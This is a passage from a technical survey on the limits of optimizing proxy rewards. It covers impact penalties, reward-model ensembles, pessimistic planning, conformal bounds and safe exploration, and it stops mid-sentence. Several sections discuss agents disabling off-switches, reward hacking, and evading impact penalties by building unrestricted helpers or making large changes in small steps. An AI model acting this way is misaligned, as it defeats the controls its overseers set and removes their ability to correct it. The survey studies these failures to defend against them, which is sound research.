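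When there are many features, the formula can give a low score to a large change. Suppose there are 40 independent features, each with two equally likely values, so that every combination has a probability of about one in a trillion. If an AI forced 20 of them to values of its choice, R would be only about one in a million. Total variation, which adds up the differences instead of taking the largest, would be almost 1, its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, though, that softer versions of the maximum might work.

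They also describe ways to permit wanted effects. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. The owners announce success if the chosen stock beats all the others, and the penalty R compares only worlds in which they make that announcement. The AI can then pick the winning stock without penalty, since a lucky random choice would have led to the same announcement, but its other effects still count toward R.

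### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

R(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from *x* to *y*. With γ = 1, it is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The simplest deviation measure is the *unreachability* of the baseline state, 1 − R(current; baseline). This hits its maximum as soon as the agent cannot return to the baseline, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

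*d* = (1/|S|) · Σ over *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0).

A small grid shows the difference. The agent (A) can push the box (B) but not pull it, and has to reach the goal (G). Walls are marked #.

```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . B . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

The shortest route takes five moves and starts with the agent pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. The other route takes seven moves, with the agent going around to the left of the box and pushing it right. The table shows how many arrangements of agent and box the agent can reach with no time limit if the goal is treated as an ordinary square.

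| Position of the box | From the start | After the push down | After the push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start square, agent above or to the left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Start square, agent elsewhere | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Corner below the start square | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One square to the right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Three other corners | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 47 |

Pushing the box down makes 50 of the 60 arrangements unreachable, a relative reachability penalty of 0.83. Pushing it right makes 13 unreachable, a penalty of 0.22. Neither push is exactly reversible, since even after the push right, an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability of the starting state is therefore 1 in both cases.

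Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, each move costs 1, and the baseline is the starting state. Both routes incur the penalty for five moves. With relative reachability, the short route scores 45 − 4.17λ and the long one 43 − 1.08λ, so the agent takes the long route once λ exceeds 0.65. Staying put scores zero, so the agent prefers it only when λ exceeds about 40. With unreachability, the scores are 45 − 5λ and 43 − 5λ, so the agent never prefers the long route.

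### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

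penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

AUP reward = proxy reward − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the box grid has six auxiliary rewards, one for each square the box can occupy, and each is worth 1 if the agent can get the box to that square. Pushing the box down leaves one square reachable and pushing it right leaves five, so the scaled penalties are 5/6 and 1/6.

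Turner and colleagues view reward design as a process in which designers repeatedly correct the proxy after seeing its faults. The agent must therefore not destroy anything it would need to pursue the corrected reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random because an action such as breaking factory equipment hinders many goals.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply here, but AUP counts it as a large change.

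### What each baseline wrongly rewards

| Baseline | Situation | Behaviour wrongly rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person | Taking the sushi away so that nobody eats it |
| Inaction since the start | The agent earns reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls | Putting the vase back after collecting the reward |
| Inaction at the last step only (stepwise) | The agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase inside | Leaving the door open |

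With the starting state as baseline, the agent is penalized for changes made by other people and by nature, so it has a reason to prevent them. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start removes this incentive, because those changes also happen in that baseline. But if the agent is rewarded for saving a vase that would otherwise break, this baseline penalizes it for every step that the vase stays intact. Once it has the reward, it can lower the penalty by breaking the vase.

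The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after it is dropped from a tall building, the method needs a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing further. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows how this fails in the door example. When the agent opens the door, the forecast already includes the broken vase, and the agent is penalized for it. A broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

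"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" returns to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. It rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks that would also have been achievable under that baseline. The paper proves that in deterministic environments this gives the agent no incentive to interfere, meaning that without a task reward, no policy earns more than the baseline policy. To stop the agent from undoing its own good work, designers can keep rewarding it while the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that no proposed baseline prevents harmful undoing while allowing the useful kind.

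Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a stepwise penalty would then not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway.

### Gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure on small grids, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. In the box task, agents with no penalty or an unreachability penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. In the sushi task, the unpenalized agent scored 0.8, but adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0. In the vase task, the unpenalized agent scored 0.98, while discounted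 relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. A badly chosen penalty can cause harm that an unpenalized agent mostly avoids. These scores use the best λ for each method, chosen with a performance measure that a real designer would not have.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used five grids to test whether an agent would trap a crate, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or block a pallet moving towards a person. AUP with forecasts of delayed effects passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed the first three, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough for AUP to work.

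*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns, but none for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the distribution of cells after the agent acts with the distribution that would have resulted if it had done nothing. Agents trained only on the task performed well but caused large side effects.

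*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. A neural network produced this reward by compressing each view of the grid into one number. The table compares AUP with the same training algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% as large | Higher |
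| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% as large | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as large | Similar |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 39% as large | 11% higher |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the static tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when there was random growth. Using more than two auxiliary rewards made AUP perform worse, for unexplained reasons. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

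### Tests on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language models. They replaced the auxiliary rewards with scores *q*ᵢ from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and compared each action with a cautious baseline action *a*₀. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|,

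where U is its own score for the action. After each step, the method adds η(loss − α) to λ, where α is the target average loss and η a step size. The weight therefore rises after harmful actions and falls after harmless ones.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that involve ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

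| Setting | Avoidable violations | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The penalty cut violations by about 40% at the loosest target without clearly reducing reward. Separate calls to Sonnet identified the violations, so the results depend on that model's judgement. Overman and Bayati also prove that the average loss after T steps is at most α + (λ̄/η + 1)/T when λ starts at zero, where λ̄ is a weight large enough to force the baseline action everywhere. With η = 0.1, λ̄ = 1 and a 5% target, the average loss could still be as high as 16% after 100 steps. They caution that controlling a long-run average does not suit very rare catastrophes.

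*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects without trying to reduce them. It gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted a change as a side effect if it was not on a list of those the user's request authorized. Side effects occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, models made changes without asking for clarification in 38.8% of runs, although they had been instructed to ask. The overall side-effect rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though both models completed over 85% of the tasks.

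An authorization list avoids the problem of choosing a baseline. The agent is penalized for any unrequested change, however small, but can make a large change without penalty if it was requested. But someone has to write the list for every task.

### Evasion through helpers and small steps

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might build a helper that pursues the proxy without restriction, and then do nothing and incur no further penalty. AUP penalizes building the helper only if this changes the agent's own abilities, and the agent might design one that doesn't. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that helpers let an agent gain more power than such a penalty should allow, but not lose more. Penalties on lost abilities are thus harder to evade than penalties on gained ones. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of features is harder to evade this way, because a helper's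 effects on the world would show up in it.

The stepwise baseline also lets an agent make a large change in small steps. If every action earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 0.01, the agent gains 0.99 each time, and nothing limits the number of actions. Bounding the task score and using inaction since the start as the baseline would restore the B/λ limit, but would again reward the agent for undoing its own good effects. Armstrong and Levinstein add that many separate low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch, not a general solution.

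### When useful work changes a great deal

A common suggestion is to start with a very large λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first thing the agent does may instead be dangerous. Suppose a safe plan has a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 0.6, and a dangerous plan scores 1 on both. The agent does nothing with λ above 1 and chooses the dangerous plan with λ below 1, so no value of λ makes it choose the safe plan. If the safe plan's impact were 0.2, any λ between 0.625 and 2.5 would work. In general, a suitable λ exists only if the safe plan has a higher ratio of task score to impact than the dangerous one.

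*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks low impact strictly above the task reward instead of trading one off against the other. It measures impact with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs. It proves that the probability of violating any of its safety properties stays bounded even if the agent learns each objective with some error. But the ranking also rules out useful work that requires a large measured impact.

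Chaotic environments make the problem worse. If every movement eventually changes the weather, all actions have a large impact, and Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with better predictions will detect more of these effects. They endorse Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances instead of comparing single histories. In their 2021 paper, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that did this.

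### Choosing what to count

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing λ does not help, because the penalty ranks the two reactions in the wrong order. A penalty that distinguished toxins from oxygen would solve this, but its designer would need to know which effects matter, and impact measures were meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. The same per-kilogram penalty could also discourage unexpected benefits, such as a cheap way to capture carbon dioxide.

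Turner and colleagues reply that random auxiliary rewards worked in their experiments, so designers may not need to list what matters. This is good evidence that random rewards work in environments where damage blocks many goals at once, but weaker evidence that they would work in the plant, where a toxic leak might hardly affect the AI's ability to pursue most goals.

### When small impact implies small loss

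Turner and colleagues prove one result that holds for every true reward between 0 and 1 per step. If an agent can get from state *s* to state *s*′ in *k*₁ steps and back in *k*₂, both with certainty, then the highest attainable values in the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where *k* is the larger of *k*₁ and *k*₂.

With γ = 0.99 and *k* = 10, this is 9.6 out of 100. If the agent cannot return, the loss can be the full 100. An easily reversible change therefore only slightly reduces what the agent can still achieve, whatever the true reward is. But the result does not cover harm done along the way. A robot that locks someone in a room for an hour can unlock the door at any time, but the person has still lost the hour. The result also does not ensure that anyone will correct the proxy afterwards, or that people keep the same abilities as the agent.

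An agent can remain able to achieve each auxiliary goal separately while losing the ability to achieve them all. Suppose an agent has enough fuel for two errands and wastes half of it. It can still do either errand, but not both. If each errand has its own auxiliary reward, the AUP penalty is zero. If the true reward is the number of errands completed, the attainable value has fallen from 2 to 1. Relative reachability over all states would penalize this, because the agent can no longer reach the state with both errands done.

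Overman and Bayati state the condition needed for a more direct guarantee. For some constant *c* > 0, the penalty of every action must be at least *c* times its true loss. Suppose no action's score exceeds the baseline action's by more than B. The agent chooses an action over the baseline only if λ times its penalty is at most B, so

true loss ≤ B/(*c*λ).

If any harmful action has no penalty, no positive *c* satisfies the condition, and no λ gives a guarantee. A positive *c* can also be too small to be useful. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so if all the true value depends on one state in the box grid, losing that state adds only 1/60 to the penalty. With a billion states, losing it would add only a billionth, and a λ large enough to prevent the loss would also stop the agent from doing almost anything else. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more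 weight and learning the weights from human feedback, but those weights would be another proxy.

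## Estimating the boundary from data

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on a number that someone has to supply, such as a quantilizer's average proxy error or the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If data could show which outputs the proxy misjudges, an optimizer could avoid them and nobody would have to guess the number. Most attempts look for a measurable sign of error, because measuring the error itself requires the true value.

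### Disagreement between reward models

Developers most often estimate the boundary by training several reward models and distrusting the outputs that the models score differently. This works if the models make their mistakes on different outputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, fine-tuning each of five pretraining runs five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest summarization models, for example, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But in best-of-16 selection on summarization and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different outputs more than half the time. Each model also gave its top-ranked outputs much higher scores than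 models from other pretraining runs did.

To use an ensemble as a proxy, developers have to combine its scores. They usually take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

cautious score = −β · log(average over members of exp(−score/β)).

An imagined adversary chooses weights for the ensemble members to minimize their weighted average score plus β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting minimum approaches the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

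Suppose five models score an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3. The mean is 7 and the variance is 5. With β = 1, the formula gives 4.6 and the variance rule gives 4.5. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 3.8 but the variance rule gives 2, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also a rough estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

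Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. Even so, every member of the ensemble gave high scores to some flawed outputs. Summarizers tuned for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those tuned for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

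Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much a shared error costs. If J judges have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

is the number of independent judges that would do equally well. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

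If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overrates the best-scoring of K candidates by at most σ·√(2 log K / J_eff) on average, apart from any constant offset. With σ = 1 and K = 32, this limit is 2.63 for a single judge, 2.15 for these four judges, and 1.32 for four independent ones.

Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that they do not share. If three judges all give an answer 9, its true quality may be 9, or it may be 4 with all three overrating it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any function to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. No analysis of the scores alone can therefore detect a shared error.

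Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside measurement of quality. If the outside judge makes random errors, they look exactly like a shared error. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this, but such judges may be hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Another experiment tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a small model that was right only 3% of the time. On the 120 test problems, the answer with the highest mean score was correct 10.0% of the time, although 36.7% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. Using five judges beat using a single judge by 2.8 percentage points on average. Five other ways of using the scores, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, got between 7.5%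 and 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the mean.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn such data into a guarantee. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was not useful. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.017 would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

### Bayesian uncertainty

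A single reward model can also come with an uncertainty estimate. A language model first converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, *z*, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A Bayesian version starts with a normal distribution over the weights and narrows it with each comparison in the training data. The uncertainty of an answer is then

*u* = √(*z*ᵀH⁻¹*z*), with H = λI + Σ (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)ᵀ,

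where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ describe the preferred and rejected answers in each comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how narrow the starting distribution is.

Suppose *z* has two features, λ is 1, and in all 99 training comparisons the answers differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with 1 in the first feature and 0 in the second has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an answer with those values swapped has an uncertainty of 1. The estimate is correctly higher for the feature in which the training answers never differed. But if an answer is unusual in a way that neither feature measures, its uncertainty does not change.

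*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this Bayesian method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which runs one model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. No method was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and the Bayesian method did much better when it started from a model already tuned to predict preferences. The comparison used fixed test sets and did not optimize anything against the reward models, so it does not show which estimate stays reliable under selection.

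### Distance from familiar outputs

Error is also likely when an output is unlike those on which people expect the proxy to work. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes each answer by the prediction error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they receive a larger penalty.

The network was trained only on answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated 512 answers to each question.

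| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty also beat 79.3%, the reward model's best accuracy at any number of samples. On the two harder tests, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty did not find a region where this reward model was useful there.

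The penalty's effectiveness depends on which features are predicted and on the size of the predictor. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with 512 samples, predicting the reward model's features gave 81.0% accuracy, while predicting those of a random network gave at most 74.9%. Larger predictors fitted the features better but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they predicted the features of those answers well too. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the gain may come from favouring familiar formatting.

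### Optimizing a lower bound

Pessimism means choosing the action with the best lower bound on its value instead of the best estimate. Suppose the proxy error of action *x* is never larger than *u*(*x*) in size, and the agent picks the action *x̂* that maximizes S(*x*) − *u*(*x*). For any other action *x*,

V(*x̂*) ≥ S(*x̂*) − *u*(*x̂*) ≥ S(*x*) − *u*(*x*) ≥ V(*x*) − 2*u*(*x*).

If *x* is the best action, a pessimistic agent loses at most twice *u*(*x*), the uncertainty about that action. An ordinary maximizer that picks *x̂* can lose *u*(*x*) + *u*(*x̂*), and it tends to pick actions with large errors. A pessimistic agent therefore needs good data on only some good action, while an ordinary maximizer needs it on every action it might choose.

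Choosing the action with the highest lower bound on reward is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything new. Suppose the log has 10,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four trials of action B, with an average of 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 0.01 for A and 0.68 for B, so the lower bounds are 0.59 and 0.22, and the agent picks A. Over many steps, the agent's loss relative to a good policy is at most twice the sum of the uncertainties for the states and actions that policy visits. The log must cover those states and actions, and the uncertainties must include errors in predicting what happens next.

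In that example the log records true rewards, so the only error is sampling noise. If it recorded proxy scores, more data would narrow the interval around the average proxy score, which may be far from the true value. Suppose someone measures the true value of 100 of the thousand plans, picked at random, and the agent treats every other plan as a possible disaster. The agent then takes the best measured plan, which is worth 99.0 on average, compared with 90.05 for the best quantilizer. But a language model seldom writes the same answer twice, so someone has to infer *u* for new answers from their resemblance to measured ones.

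Such inferences assume that the average size of the proxy error is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states explicitly. Singha gives a reward less weight when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators disagree. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The three annotators were simulated, and an error shared by every model and annotator would violate the assumption.

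Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter applied pessimism to whole models of the world in 2020. Their idealized agent keeps a set of world models that together hold most of the probability, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It can also hand control to a human mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less. The proof requires the true world to be among the models considered, and nobody can run the agent because it must plan under an enormous set of models. The guarantee also covers only new kinds of event, so it does not rule out kinds of harm the mentor has already caused.

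### A terrain the designer never saw

Designers often know one more thing about a proxy, namely the situations for which they wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this knowledge to work out where a written reward is uninformative. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the resulting behaviour),

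where the behaviour is what the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over true rewards. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so they use approximations. One treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as if it were a set of expert demonstrations.

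Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot with only dirt, grass and a goal in mind. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.5 for each square of grass, with no penalty for lava. When the robot is in use, the short route to the goal crosses two squares of lava and four of dirt, and a detour crosses ten of dirt. The written reward is 9.6 for the short route and 9.0 for the detour, so a robot that maximizes it drives into the lava.

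There was no lava in training, so the value assigned to lava could not have changed the robot's behaviour there. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava's value, and the robot keeps its initial beliefs. For example, if it initially considered values of −10, 0 and 10 per lava square equally likely, it would still consider them equally likely after seeing the written reward.

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Detour |
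|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.4 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 9.0 |
| Average | 9.6 | 9.0 |

A robot that maximizes the average still takes the short route. Uncertainty protects it only if it also plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder version, the robot saw each square as 50 numbers, none of which marked lava. Cautious planning with the inferred rewards still led the robot into lava less often than following the literal reward did. Cautious planning worked less well when the designer defined the reward through a terrain classifier, since the classifier could mistake lava for the goal.

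The method also handled features that were correlated in training but not in the test. Two sensors gave matching readings on every training square, but in the test one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the goal. The robot went to the square that both sensors classified as the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold. The worst case is also meaningful only relative to a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which route looks safest. The robot's starting beliefs must also include a reward close to the true one. If the robot could describe terrain only by its colour values, perhaps no weighted sum of them would penalize lava correctly, and the guarantee would fail without the robot showing any uncertainty.

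### Conformal prediction when the optimizer chooses

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set a limit on the next error, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. For example, if we measure the proxy error on 99 plans from the base distribution, we can use the 90th smallest error as the limit. The error of a new plan from the same distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the limit.

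For the thousand plans, the limit is zero in almost every sample. It is correct for 99.9% of new plans, but never for an agent that always takes the top-scoring plan. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies this problem for designed molecules. Researchers train a model on measured molecules and then use it to choose which molecules to make next, so the new molecules depend on the old data.

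The remedy is to weight each measured error by its density ratio and to treat the new case, with its own weight, as a possible unlimited error. For a policy that draws from the top 10% of plans, only measured plans from that tenth get any weight. A 90% limit needs at least nine of them, and a sample of 99 contains about ten. The same sample contains about one plan from the top 1%, so for a policy that draws from that group the method, used correctly, gives no finite limit instead of a wrong one. Getting nine such plans would take about 900 measurements. For a policy that always takes the top plan, it would take about 9,000, and the sample would then include the flawed plan itself about nine times.

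Weighted conformal prediction needs density ratios, and when the model chooses the new cases, each ratio depends on what the model would have proposed if it had been trained on slightly different data. In a comparison in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), estimated ratios worked nearly as well as exact ones. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved that conformal guarantees extend in principle to any distribution. The general method is far too slow to run, but they derived practical versions for several kinds of shift that a learning agent causes, and tested them on synthetic optimization and active-learning tasks.

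The weighted method assumes that choosing a case does not change what its score means. This holds for a molecule's binding strength, which does not depend on how the molecule was chosen, but fails for test scores, which stop measuring understanding once teachers drill students for the test. The guarantee also covers only how often errors exceed the limit, not how large they are.

### When a program can learn to spot the unfamiliar

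Several of these methods would be safer if a program could reliably recognise inputs unlike its training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a program can learn to do this from examples of familiar inputs alone, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no method works in general, and under some conditions none works even without overlap. For standard fully connected networks and inputs that do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

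Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which further assumptions help. In the table, "learnable" means that a method eventually reaches any required accuracy. The last column shows whether the number of examples it needs can be calculated in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
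| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one side has a smooth density | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

If a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a simple method is to accept any input that lies within the gap's width of a training example. This method never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it can need a huge number of examples. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, the gap is 0.1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Each example then covers at most a fifth of the range in each dimension, so covering the cube takes at least about 10 million examples in 10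 dimensions and more than 10⁶⁹ in 100. Real data may occupy a much smaller region, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this kind of structure may be why detectors do reasonably well in practice.

Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem, because the flawed plan among the thousand belongs to the base distribution and the detector would accept it.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

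Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can estimate the boundary from data, because nobody can write down the true objective and so nobody knows the distribution of the proxy's errors. Results such as those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the outcome of strong optimization depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. Developers therefore cannot tell beforehand whether more optimization will help or harm, or at what point harm will begin. Maier and colleagues consider harm the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and conclude that its optimization needs a principled limit.

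The claim about the breaking point is correct if we make no further assumptions. The thousand-plan proxy has the same scores as one that is exact for every plan, and a sample of 100 plans with measured true values usually looks the same in both cases. When it does, any rule based on those data must recommend the same *n* for both proxies, even though best-of-*n* keeps improving as *n* grows for the exact proxy and is best at *n* = 13 for the flawed one.

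Even when nobody can write down the objective, people may still be able to judge individual outputs against it. If they check *m* independent outputs from the base distribution and find no serious flaw, the rate of serious flaws is, as before, below about 3/*m* with 95% confidence, so best-of-*n* returns a seriously flawed output with probability at most 3*n*/*m*. After 3,000 clean checks, best-of-10 has at most a 1% chance of returning a serious flaw. This identifies an amount of optimization at which serious flaws are still rare, but it does not locate the breaking point.

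Stronger assumptions allow more to be estimated from data. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues works if there is a known limit on the angle between the two rewards, and Gao and colleagues used a fitted curve to predict best-of-*n* results at much larger *n*. Both methods assume something about behaviour that nobody has yet measured. Ordinary data can make these assumptions more plausible but cannot prove them.

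The claim that harm is the default is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results on tails are proved only for specific families of distributions. Those results also describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter and don't show when a particular proxy fails. If the tail is unknown, so is the outcome, and that alone doesn't justify expecting harm. They expect harm because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so errors can grow in many directions. This is plausible, but they do not prove it.

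They also recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity, but if nobody knows where the breaking point is, as they assume, nobody can say how large the margin should be. Checking outputs can supply a margin, but the number of checks needed rises in proportion to the optimization. For best-of-1,000, keeping the chance of a serious flaw below 1% takes 300,000 checks that find no serious flaw, and the checkers must be able to recognise flaws that the proxy misses.

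## Widening the region without leaving it

Extending the region where a proxy can be trusted requires measuring the true value of behaviour that the existing evidence does not cover. The measurement itself may do damage. For example, when engineers tune a robot, a single trial of a bad setting can break it.

### Expanding from a safe start

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a system without trying any whose true value is below a threshold *h*. It starts from at least one setting that people know to be safe, and assumes that true value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between settings. The measurements so far give a lower bound ℓ(*x*) on the true value of each setting *x*. SafeOpt certifies a new setting *x*′ as safe once

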